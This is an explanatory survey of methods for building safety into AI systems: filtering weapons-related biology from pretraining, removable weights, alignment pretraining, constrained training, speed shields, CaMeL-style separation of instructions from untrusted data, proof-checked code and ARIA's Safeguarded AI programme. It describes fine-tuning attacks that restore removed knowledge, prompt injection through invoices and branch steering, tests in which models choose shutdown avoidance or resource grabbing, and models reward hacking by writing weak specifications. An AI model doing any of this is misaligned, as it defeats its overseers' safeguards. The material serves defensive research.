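The most direct way to keep knowledge out of a model is to remove it from the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tried this with biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

They first had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A program then searched all the training data for these terms and approved any document with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the total. They trained a small classifier model on nearly 200,000 labelled examples to score the remaining documents, and rejected those above a set score. This step let them keep harmless texts that mentioned pathogens. Finally, they trained new models from scratch on the approved text, repeating some of it so that every model received the same amount. Filtering used less than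 1% of the computation that training did.

The models had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads. For the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search had caught, between 8% and 9% of the total. For a milder version, they used the classifier during the last phase of training, which lowered the share removed in that phase to about 5%.

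They measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for more dangerous knowledge. The measure is imperfect because always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone, and made a second test that scores each possible answer separately, so that a model cannot compare them. On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance.

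O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected by the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not affect the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text.

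This resistance is strong compared with earlier methods but modest in absolute terms, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and someone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. O'Brien and colleagues expect attackers to have more trouble getting good data than computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they are fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous material.

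Filtering did not measurably reduce the models' general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension, but it removed a good deal of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) puts the filter's precision at 44% and its recall at 98%, which means that more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless and that it missed about one dangerous document in fifty. O'Brien and colleagues accept that losing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard tests don't show.

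A larger weakness of filtering is that models can still use the missing information when it is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about scientific papers and gave the models the abstract containing each answer. The filtered models did well even though they had not learned the facts in training, and so did the unfiltered model. An assistant that can search the web would therefore regain much of the knowledge the filter removed. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

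Later work suggests that filters can be more precise. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. This reduced medical ability as much as document filtering did, with less harm to other abilities. Token filtering had a stronger effect on larger models, and in their largest models, learning medicine took 7,000 times as much computation.

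### Confining knowledge to removable weights

A filter can only remove the dangerous documents it detects. Localisation offers some protection against the ones it misses. Developers leave the dangerous text in the training data but confine its effect to a small part of the network, which they delete afterwards.

The method works through the gradient, the set of error-reducing weight changes that training calculates from each batch of text. In 2024, Cloud and colleagues proposed gradient routing, which blocks parts of this signal depending on the text. Shilov and colleagues developed a successor, selective gradient masking. They set aside a few weights in every layer for the unwanted subject and sorted the training text into three groups:

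| Training text | Calculating the output | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | All weights take part | Only those set aside |
| Labelled as other subjects | The weights set aside count as zero | Only the rest |
| Unlabelled | All weights take part | All |

After training, the researchers permanently set the reserved weights to zero. This does little damage to the model's other abilities, because the text labelled as other subjects has already trained the rest of the network to work without those weights. The original gradient routing blocked the error signal as it passed back through the network, which distorted the changes to other weights and still let some of the unwanted subject reach them. Selective gradient masking calculates the whole gradient first, then cancels the changes to protected weights.

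The main advantage of this method is that it can remove what a model learns from unwanted text that nobody has labelled. Once the reserved weights specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes those weights too, even though no rule forces it to. Shilov and colleagues tested this on a model with 64 million weights, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 tokens of Spanish, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. This proportion fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

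They also removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general performance, it predicted biology text worse than models trained on filtered data. Training took about 5% more computation for the same general performance. To relearn the biology, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology text, as much as a model trained with a strict filter. A model treated with RMU, a common "unlearning" method that disrupts a finished model's internal response to a subject, needed only 13 million.

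The models were very small, and Shilov and colleagues regard the results as a proof of concept. The models were too weak to test meaningfully for dangerous abilities, so the experiments measured only how well the models predicted text. Like filtering, the method probably gives no protection when a user supplies the missing information.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, applied a related method to models with up to 5 billion weights. They gave a model a separate removable module for each sensitive subject, including virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, so that a developer could keep the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and remove it for everyone else. The result closely matched separate models trained on filtered data, and for five combinations of subjects it took a fifth as much compute to train. The separation between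 modules and shared weights is not strict. In the main experiment, with 800 million weights, about half of the batches of sensitive text also updated the shared weights, because some sharing improves performance on the sensitive subjects.

One of their smaller experiments suggests that a model can derive some of what it was never taught. They trained a model on children's stories with certain topics filtered out. It had never read stories about deadlines, but it did as well on them as an ordinary model 65% of the way through training. Presumably the other stories had taught it most of what it needed. The gap between filtered and ordinary models was far wider for medicine in Rathi and Radford's large models, so how much a filter limits a model's knowledge depends heavily on the subject and the model.

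Both forms of localisation require training from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move dangerous knowledge within models that already had it. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. They copied the experts used most heavily for dangerous text relative to ordinary text. They trained the copies on dangerous text and the originals on ordinary text, then deleted the copies.

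The treatment lowered the WMDP-Bio score of one of their models, Qwen3.5, from 83.2% to 32.4%, and ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens then raised it to 42.8%. The same fine-tuning raised the score of a version treated with RMU from 44.1% to 78.3%. The treatment is a large improvement on unlearning, but the model passes the test of safety by design only in part. Some of the knowledge stayed in the original experts and the shared weights, and Jin and colleagues used a light application of RMU to suppress it. That step is an add-on, and it may account for some of the rebound after fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning is also a milder challenge than a deliberate attempt to restore the knowledge.

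### Shaping behaviour from the start

Removing knowledge does not make a model honest or willing to be shut down. Developers usually train for these traits after pretraining, but some researchers have tried to start earlier.

As part of *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini and colleagues tried to filter out toxic and otherwise harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues report that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate through prompts than unfiltered ones, even after both had safety training. In their own tests, filtered versions of these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better either. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes. A model may even need examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. This is a hypothesis,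 but it fits the results so far.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found that adding good examples of AI behavior to the training text worked better than removing bad ones. They suspected that models pick up expectations about how AI behaves from science fiction and articles about AI risk, and then act accordingly. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the same general text but varied what it contained about AI. They then described situations to each model and asked it to choose between an aligned action, which followed the developers' intentions, and a tempting but misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources.

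The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced this to 31%. Adding invented documents in which AI systems behaved well, about 1% of the training text, reduced it to 9%. Because these documents described situations like those in the questions, Tice and colleagues also tested the model on a separate set of questions for which they had generated no documents. On those questions the rate fell from 40% to 6%, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

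The effect persisted through later training. When all the models had received the same safety training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The method lowered average performance on seven tests of ability by at most four percentage points. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit, so trying the method on an existing model takes little compute.

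These figures describe choices between two written options, and a model that picked at random would choose the misaligned one half the time. The ordinary model's 45% may reflect near-random choice as much as a bad tendency. A model that picks the right option in a questionnaire may also act differently when it has real tools and a long task. There is also no reason to think a good tendency is permanent. The later training in this comparison was meant to make the models safer, and someone who wanted to reverse the tendency would train in the other direction. Contrary to what the theory would suggest, a model given extra examples of misbehaving AI behaved better after safety training than the ordinary model did.

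### Constrained reinforcement learning

When developers train a model by reinforcement learning, they can build a safety limit into the goal. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a single score, so a large enough reward can outweigh any harm. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the two apart. If R is the total reward from an attempt at a task, C the total cost of any harm and E the average over many attempts, the algorithm looks for the behaviour that will

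maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d,

where d is a limit that the developer chooses. A common method turns the limit into a price. The algorithm maximises E[R] − λ(E[C] − d), and adjusts the price λ as it goes. If the average cost is above d, it raises λ so that harm becomes more expensive. If the average is below d, it lowers λ, though never below zero. The developer has to decide only how much harm is acceptable on average, without working out in advance how heavily to penalise it.

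Suppose, for the agent that pays a company's suppliers, that each payment to an unapproved account has a cost of 1 and the developer sets d at 0.001 per invoice. The limit then allows an average of 1,000 such payments over a million invoices. The guarantee discussed earlier for this agent was far stricter, since it allowed only a 1 in 1,000 chance of even one such payment over a million invoices.

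An average also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. If the developer measures cost in dollars and sets the limit at an average of $1 per invoice, the agent may lose $1 every time, or it may have a one in a million chance of losing $1 million on each invoice. If the true average is at most $1, Markov's inequality implies that the chance of losing $1 million or more on a given invoice is at most one in a million. But over a million invoices, the bound on the chance of at least one such loss is 100%, which rules nothing out.

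Even this bound applies only if the limit holds in use, and training cannot establish that because the algorithm can only estimate the average cost from the attempts it has made. If a serious error has a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring on each invoice, there is about a 90% chance that it will not occur in 10,000 practice invoices, and the algorithm will then get no signal to correct it.

Varshney explained why a low average error in training does not ensure that a machine learning system will be safe in use. The average error in training approaches the true average as the number of examples grows, but only if the examples come from the same distribution as the cases the system will handle. Where training examples are scarce, the model's behaviour depends on the assumptions built into the learning method. A system in use also handles a limited number of cases, so the harm it causes can be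 well above the expected average even if that average was estimated correctly. For example, a hospital that uses a model on a handful of patients cares more about the worst error than the average one.

Training also reduces only the harms that the cost function measures, which here do not include double payments. By the test of safety by design, constrained training makes a hazard rarer but does not exclude it, because the agent can still send money to any account. Payment software that cannot send money to an unapproved account would exclude the hazard, but through the system's structure rather than its training.

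### From a measured reduction to a bound

Filtering, localisation and early behavioural training have all produced large measured reductions in hazard, but none has yet produced a quantitative guarantee. A guarantee needs an upper limit on harm, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that their attacks can establish only a lower bound on the model's worst possible behaviour. A different attack might elicit worse behaviour. Roland and colleagues tested their models against an attacker with about half a million tokens of text, some 600 times less than O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data or computation would partly succeed even against models trained on filtered data.

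A score on WMDP-Bio or a number of fine-tuning steps also does not measure the probability that anybody will be harmed. An analyst could convert such a result into a probability with expert judgements like those that Murray and colleagues collected, but that probability would again be an estimate.

Hansson argues for using safer designs even when nobody can calculate the benefit. He imagines a shipbuilder with plans for an unsinkable ship and an analysis showing that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per life saved. A good engineer would still include lifeboats, he argues, because the analysis may be wrong. Designers always face some failures that they have not foreseen and cannot assign a probability to. Keeping dangerous material out of a model's training offers some protection against attacks that nobody has thought of, because it leaves less for any attack to recover.

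## Safety built into a system's structure and code

If payment software can send money only to approved accounts, the AI model inside it cannot send money anywhere else, whatever it has learned. Developers establish such limits by letting the model act only through ordinary code and proving that the code enforces them. The proof covers every output the model could produce, so it does not require understanding the model's weights.

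The simplest version is a constraint layer, also called a shield, which turns every action the model proposes into one from a permitted set. Suppose that a neural network drives a delivery vehicle that must never exceed 7 metres per second, about 25 km/h. Ten times a second, the network proposes an acceleration *a*. If *v* is the current speed, *v*ₘₐₓ the limit and Δ*t* the time until the next proposal, the layer passes on

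*a*′ = min(*a*, (*v*ₘₐₓ − *v*) ÷ Δ*t*).

At 6.9 m/s, for example, the layer passes on an acceleration of at most 1 m/s², even if the network proposes 3 m/s². The speed at the next proposal is *v* + *a*′Δ*t*, which is never more than *v*ₘₐₓ. A vehicle that starts within the limit is therefore still within it after any number of steps, even if the network produces random numbers.

The proof assumes that the speedometer is accurate and that the vehicle accelerates exactly as the layer requests. A speedometer that reads 10% low would let the vehicle reach almost 28 km/h. On a downhill road, gravity adds to the acceleration, so the engineer has to lower the cap by the most that gravity could add and fit brakes strong enough to keep the vehicle within the lower cap.

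The property belongs to the vehicle, not the network, so anyone who copies the weights into a vehicle without the layer loses the protection. The design is safe only if every command from the network to the motor passes through the layer. A motor too weak to exceed 25 km/h on the flat would be better in this respect, because a software update cannot remove its limit.

An output filter also checks what a model produces before it takes effect. But it usually relies on a learned judgement about whether text is dangerous, which can be wrong, whereas the speed limiter only compares two numbers. Constraint layers therefore suit hazards that a programmer can define exactly, in terms such as speeds, account numbers or the files a program may open, but not harmful advice.

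Even an exact limit can sometimes make a system less safe. For example, a vehicle built to go no faster than 25 km/h cannot exceed that speed to get out of the path of a lorry.

### A main controller with a backup

A system can enforce a speed limit one moment at a time, but avoiding a collision requires looking ahead. When a car is three metres from a wall and moving towards it at 10 m/s, no available action is safe, so a layer that chooses among permitted actions has none to choose from. The system must therefore avoid entering such states.

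Ammann describes a safety arrangement in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of a British research programme. A main controller, which may be an opaque neural network, normally runs the system. A monitor checks what it does, and a simpler backup controller takes over when necessary. Engineers certify the behaviour of all three together.

Suppose the backup controller only applies the brakes, which slow the car at a constant rate of *b* = 5 m/s². A car moving at speed *v* then needs *v*² ÷ (2*b*) metres to stop, or 10 metres at 10 m/s. Every tenth of a second, the monitor calculates where the proposed action would put the car by the next check, and allows the action only if the brakes could still stop the car from there. If the car is 10.5 metres from the wall and the network's proposed action is to continue at 10 m/s, the car would be 9.5 metres away at the next check, but it needs 10 metres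 to stop. The monitor therefore hands over to the backup, and the car stops half a metre from the wall.

The proof works step by step, like the one for the speed limiter. The car starts out able to stop in time. The monitor allows only actions after which the car can still stop in time, and if it blocks an action, the brakes take over while there is still room to stop. The engineer has to understand the brakes and the distance sensor but doesn't need to know anything about the network.

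On a wet road that halved the braking force, the same car would hit the wall at about 7 m/s. An engineer could assume the weaker braking from the start, but at 10 m/s the car would then have to keep 20 metres of clear road ahead, even in dry weather. Tighter assumptions allow better performance, but they also make the guarantee fail more often.

The arrangement also depends on having a safe action to fall back on. An agent that pays invoices can leave an invoice unpaid and ask a person. A safe action is harder to find for a controller that balances an electricity grid, because switching it off could cause a blackout.

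### Keeping untrusted text out of the program

A language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, so an agent that reads email, web pages or invoices may obey a sentence in them as if the user had written it. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and a list of approved accounts only partly protects against it. Developers can add a classifier that looks for suspicious text, but Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) argue in *The LLMbda Calculus* that every such detector leads to new attacks that evade it, and that none provides a guarantee.

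CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), separates instructions from data in the structure of the system. It builds on a two-model pattern that the software developer Simon Willison suggested in 2023. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parts fit together. A privileged language model sees the user's request, which the design treats as trusted, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined language model reads the untrusted material but has no access to tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes every tool call.

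For a request to pay this month's bill from a paper supplier, the program might be:

    invoice = find_latest_invoice("Northgate Paper")
    amount  = ask_quarantined_model("What is the total?", invoice)
    account = look_up_approved_account("Northgate Paper")
    pay(account, amount)

The privileged model writes all four lines before any model reads the invoice. Whatever the invoice contains, the quarantined model can only supply a value for the amount. It cannot add a fifth line that sends an email or makes another payment.

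It can still supply a false amount, so the interpreter also attaches a record to each value, showing where the value came from and who may read it. Anything the interpreter calculates from the value inherits the record. The developer writes policies, which are small functions that check the records before each tool call and allow or refuse the call. A payment policy could refuse any account number that came from an invoice and require the user to confirm any amount that did. An email policy could refuse to send payroll figures outside the personnel department.

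In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed the design as an exception to two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". CaMeL's guarantee holds even if an attacker manipulates the quarantined model. Complete control of that model would only let the attacker choose some values.

### What the separation guarantees, and what it costs

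Garby and colleagues measured how much of this protection comes from the structure and how much from the policies. They used the banking part of AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection. The banking part pairs each of 16 user tasks with nine attacks, which gives 144 combinations. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool call that would never appear in a program written for the user's task, so separating the two models generally defeats the attack by itself. In the other 47, the program already contains the kind of call the attacker wants, so the protection has to come from the policies.

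CaMeL completes fewer tasks with the policies switched on. In tests by Garby and colleagues, it completed 18 of 48 attempts at the banking tasks (37.5%) with each of two models, about half as many as without the policies. The policies blocked every attack in the runs that finished, while a few attacks succeeded without them. Garby and colleagues also cite another group's comparison, in which CaMeL with policies completed 7 of 21 tasks on a workplace messaging system. Many ordinary requests require untrusted data to affect something important, so a strict policy has to block them.

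*SPA* (2026), a proposal for agents that keep information between requests, points out that CaMeL's guarantee also depends on the developer writing a correct and complete policy for each tool. If a developer forgets to restrict a new file-sharing tool, the interpreter will not block unsafe calls to it.

Untrusted data can also influence a program without altering it. If a user asks the agent to pay an invoice today if it is overdue and next week if it is not, the date on the invoice determines which branch runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, calls this "branch steering", and its design permits it. An attacker who controls the data can choose only among branches already in the trusted program, but the choice may still matter.

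Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter can lose track of some indirect influences of this kind, and CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is sound. CaMeL's developers called a formal treatment a "crucial direction" for further work. Garby and colleagues provide a formal treatment of their own system, a small programming language in which every value carries a label such as "untrusted" or "secret". They prove, roughly, that changing the untrusted data cannot change the probabilities of the trusted results, though it might still affect whether the program finishes. A computer has checked the proof, which applies to the same program that calls the language model when the agent runs.

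Users sometimes want an agent to act on untrusted data, so the language has an explicit command for treating a value as trusted, and an auditor can find each use of it in the program. With this command, the agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and pay whatever it specified, and the attacker had replaced the file. The program did what the user requested, and tracking where data came from cannot reveal that a file's contents are fraudulent.

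Even if an agent resisted every attack in the 47 harder combinations, the test would establish only that its resistance rate is at least about 92%, at 95% confidence. The theorem, by contrast, covers attacks nobody has tried, as long as the program never uses the command. But it assumes that developers have labelled the data sources correctly and kept the checks on sensitive tools.

The privileged model can still write a bad program by mistake. Nikolaou and colleagues address part of that problem by checking the program before it runs. They translate it into a finite set of states, one for each point the program can reach, and a standard verification tool searches every path for violations of rules such as "never disconnect a computer before the response team has approved it". Unlike CaMeL's policies, which check only the current tool call, these rules can cover the whole run. They can require,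 for example, that an incident ticket is eventually closed. If the tool finds a path that breaks a rule, the privileged model receives a description of the path and tries to repair the program.

To keep the number of states finite, the translation allows each loop to run any number of times. The tool may therefore reject a safe program because of a path that could never occur, but it won't miss a violation because a loop ran longer than expected.

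### Turning a network into readable code

Constraint layers and interpreters leave the learned part opaque. Another approach replaces it with a readable program that does the same thing. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) did this automatically for very small networks.

The researchers used recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a set of numbers, the hidden state, from each item to the next. For each task, they searched for the smallest network that made no mistakes on the test examples, then simplified its weights without changing its behaviour. When they plotted the hidden states, the points often formed tight clusters or a regular grid. A program assigned whole numbers or bits to the clusters, recorded how each input moved the network from one cluster to another in a table, and searched for the shortest formula that reproduced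 that table.

For example, the hidden states of a network trained to add binary numbers formed four clusters, one for each combination of two bits. One bit was the digit to output and the other was the digit to carry, as in addition on paper. The resulting Python program implemented the standard method that computer chips use for addition. Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, including those not in the tests.

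The method produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 from examples of inputs and outputs, but failed on 13 of the 32 that the method solved. All the tasks were simple operations on lists of 10 or 20 numbers, such as adding the last three items. The largest network needed only 81 numbers in its hidden state, and 16 tasks needed just one. Michaud and colleagues had discarded tasks that their networks could not learn perfectly, so the success rate measures how often they could extract an algorithm that a network had already learned.

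Some failures came from noise that blurred the clusters. Others occurred because the method detects only discrete states, and the network stored a quantity as a continuous value, for example when finding the most frequent number in a list. Language models store most of what they learn in continuous values, and they have billions of weights. Michaud and colleagues call their work "a modest first attempt", and a program for adding numbers is much simpler than one for recognising a face or summarising a contract.

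If the method scaled, the proof would apply to the extracted program. A developer would have to run that program instead of the network, because the two might differ on untested inputs.

### AI-written code that comes with a proof

Current language models can also write programs directly, which avoids the need to extract anything from their weights. The model stays opaque, but the code it writes can have a proof attached.

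Suppose a company wants a function that sorts a list of payments by date. A person writes the specification, perhaps with help from a model. The AI then writes the function and a proof that it meets the specification for every possible list. A proof checker accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of logical rules.

Finding such a proof may take an enormous search, but checking it is mechanical, just as anyone can check a completed sudoku without knowing how it was solved. The checker can therefore be a small program that experts examine closely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, bases its strategy on this kind of checking, so that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". A correct checker will reject a false proof even if the model that produced it made a mistake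 or was trying to deceive its users.

The company still has to trust everything beneath the code. The compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, can introduce faults, and the processor can behave differently from its manual. Researchers can extend proofs to cover these layers, but a proof needs an unambiguous description of the processor, and some manuals describe it only in hundreds of pages of ordinary prose.

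The best-known example of verified software is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls how other programs use memory and hardware. According to ARIA, verifying its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, or roughly one person-year per 340 lines. At that rate, a million-line program would take about 2,900 person-years, and probably more, since the effort has tended to grow faster than program size. CompCert, a verified compiler, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

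HACMS, a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), tested seL4 and other verified components in real vehicles, including a helicopter that can carry a crew. Ammann reports that the components held up against sustained attack by professional testers. A failed attack shows little by itself, as with any red-teaming, but here a proof had already ruled out the faults it covered, and the testers were looking for errors in its assumptions, such as a wrong description of the hardware. Even if nobody understands an AI program, a verified kernel can confine it by blocking its access to memory and devices that it has no permission to use.

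Language models may greatly reduce the cost. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark with 12,504 specifications, for which ordinary language models had to write both a program and a proof:

| Language | Specifications that models met with a checked proof |
|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% |
| Rust, with the Verus verifier | 44% |
| Lean | 27% |

Dafny searches for many proof steps automatically, which probably explains much of the difference. The figures come from 2025 models, and ARIA reports that performance on such benchmarks has been improving. However, the benchmark supplied the specifications, so it measured whether models could meet them, not whether they could write good ones. The tasks were also much smaller than an operating system.

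### ARIA's programme and its change of course

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is the largest public attempt to turn these ideas into working systems, and it has changed considerably since it began. It started with a plan by David Dalrymple, who was first author on the guaranteed safe AI proposal. In *Safeguarded AI* (2024), Dalrymple proposed building a "gatekeeper", a specialised AI that would let an autonomous agent act only within agreed limits.

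The gatekeeper would have three components, each based on an existing frontier model. One would help experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a specification of safety. Another would search for proofs that the probability of harm is below a given limit. The third would use training to turn a powerful model into a network simple enough for such proofs to succeed. Dalrymple hoped to demonstrate the resulting system in a domain such as electricity grids or clinical trials, and to beat existing methods there on both performance and reliability.

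Behind the engineering lay a political aim. If scientists agreed that gatekeepers were feasible, governments and companies might agree to use frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. Dalrymple thought that such cooperation would become rational if the work took less than 15 years and produced more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI along the way. Each part of the programme set out to answer an objection:

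| Part of the 2024 plan | Objection it was to answer | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for models, specifications and proofs | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | Expanded |
| Machine learning | Provably safe systems would not be competitive | Cancelled |
| Applications | Nobody would adopt such systems | Redirected to cybersecurity |

According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation for the machine-learning part of the programme. It funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled the award. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that each frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he had expected. He now thought that ordinary models would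 soon acquire most of the abilities he had planned to fund, and that ARIA would probably not have found a proposal worth funding.

Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, gives two reasons for the new direction in the May 2026 plan. One is the speed of AI progress, which led ARIA to move the £18 million into tools that any capable model can use. The other is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI.

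ARIA's plans for applications changed for a related reason. Nine teams had begun work on quantitative guarantees for safety-critical uses, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page explains that ARIA had hoped to show a way of deploying AI that was much less risky than giving everyone a general chatbot. This made sense only if companies might keep the most dangerous models from the public, and ARIA concluded that events had proved this assumption wrong. It let the nine projects finish but dropped the next round of funding for physical systems. One team, which worked on pharmaceutical supply chains, had by then interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of their processes. This work is useful groundwork for a specification but does not yet provide a guarantee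 about an AI system.

ARIA is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Under the call for proposals, teams work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent red team attacks it in the seventh week, and everyone reviews the results in the eighth. The first cycle was due to begin in September 2026, so it is too early to judge whether the method works on software of this importance.

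ARIA changed course before anyone had tried to build a gatekeeper, so the change is weak evidence about whether gatekeepers are possible. Neither of Ammann's reasons for it is a mathematical obstacle. The 2024 plan aimed to limit the harm that an AI agent causes in the world, while most of the current work aims to prove that software written with AI's help is correct. ARIA estimates that such proofs could stop only the kinds of cyberattack that account for 30–40% of the total cost, since the rest involve methods such as deceiving staff or tampering with suppliers. Ammann keeps guarantees for physical systems as a later goal.

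### A correct proof of the wrong specification

A proof checker can verify that code meets its specification, but not that the specification describes what people want. For the function that sorts payments, a careless specification might require only that no payment in the output be dated earlier than the one before it. A function that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the checker would accept a proof that it does.

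The author could add that the output must contain every payment in the input and no others. But if the company made two identical $500 payments on the same day, a function could merge them into one and still comply. So even for sorting, one of the simplest tasks in computing, the author needs a third attempt at the specification, requiring that each payment appear exactly as many times in the output as in the input.

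Reviewers can find such gaps by checking whether plainly wrong outputs, such as the empty list, satisfy the specification. Like other testing, this catches only the errors that someone thinks to try. It is still an improvement, because a specification is usually much shorter than the program, and a person can read it.

AI makes the problem more pressing because it makes proofs faster to produce. A team that spent years on a proof had to think about every line of the specification, but nobody has to if a model finds the proof in an hour. Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and wants tools that show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Her reading list includes a March 2026 paper by Lahiri whose title calls "intent formalization", or turning what people want into a formal statement, "a grand challenge for reliable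 coding".

Developers could also ask a model to write the specification. Nikolaou and colleagues do this for some of the rules in their system. A language model proposes requirements based on the user's request, and ordinary code rejects any that are malformed or mention tools that do not exist. That code cannot detect a well-formed requirement that does not match what the user wanted.

A model that writes both the specification and the proof can easily succeed by specifying very little. Dalrymple argues that because a proof must cover all cases, proof checkers provide a training signal that is hard to "reward hack", meaning to score well on without doing the intended task. This is true when someone else sets the specification, but if the model can change it, rewarding accepted proofs in training also rewards weak specifications.

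ARIA warns that a specification may be incomplete, that the description of possible attacks may omit real ones, and that assumptions may fail once the software is in use. Its programme includes a red team partly to find these faults. A successful attack on verified code would reveal one of them, and the team could correct it in the next cycle. This works for software that people can attack repeatedly in a laboratory, but it is less useful for a specification whose first serious failure would be a disaster.

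How hard a specification is to write depends on what it describes. A rule such as "No payment goes to an account outside this list" refers only to things the program can inspect. Dalrymple notes that requirements on an AI system's inputs and outputs can capture some properties, such as giving the same answer when someone slightly alters an image, but not any kind of physical safety. To require that a grid controller not cause a blackout, an engineer also needs a mathematical description of the grid, and the proof can be no more reliable than that description.

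## Guarantees relative to a model of the world

The same output from an AI system can have very different outcomes depending on the circumstances. An instruction to switch off a power line for repairs is routine when the neighbouring lines have spare capacity, but on a cold evening when they are nearly full, it can overload them one after another and black out a city. Predicting which will happen requires a world model, a mathematical description of how a system's outputs affect its surroundings.

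Dalrymple and colleagues built the guaranteed safe AI approach around this step from outputs to outcomes. They hope a world model will often be simpler than the AI system it helps check. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than any method of playing chess well. An engineer might likewise be able to describe how a grid responds to a switch without understanding how a neural network selects which switch to throw.

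### Three components and three criteria

The framework has three components: a safety specification, a world model that predicts outcomes, and a verifier that checks whether the AI system meets the specification in that model. For Dalrymple and colleagues, a system is guaranteed safe if these components give it a quantitative guarantee that meets three criteria:

1. The specification expresses how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
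2. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification with respect to the world model.
3. The world model covers every future effect of the system and its environment that matters to the specification. Where feasible, it errs on the side of including too many possibilities.

An appendix to the paper states this mathematically. A policy π is a rule for choosing the system's next action based on everything the system has observed and done so far. A world model *m* takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what could happen next. A specification φ assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of harm. The verifier calculates or estimates φ(π, *m*), and the system qualifies if the result falls within a permitted range, for example at most 2%.

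The world model returns a set of distributions because engineers are often unsure of the probabilities. If they know only that a valve sticks between once in 1,000 uses and once in 500, the model can include the whole range, and the guarantee has to hold for every value in it.

A proof that φ(π, *m*) is at most 2% would be just as valid if *m* described a grid that did not exist. Only the third criterion connects the proof to the real world, and no proof can establish that a model has left nothing out. Most objections to the framework are therefore about this criterion.

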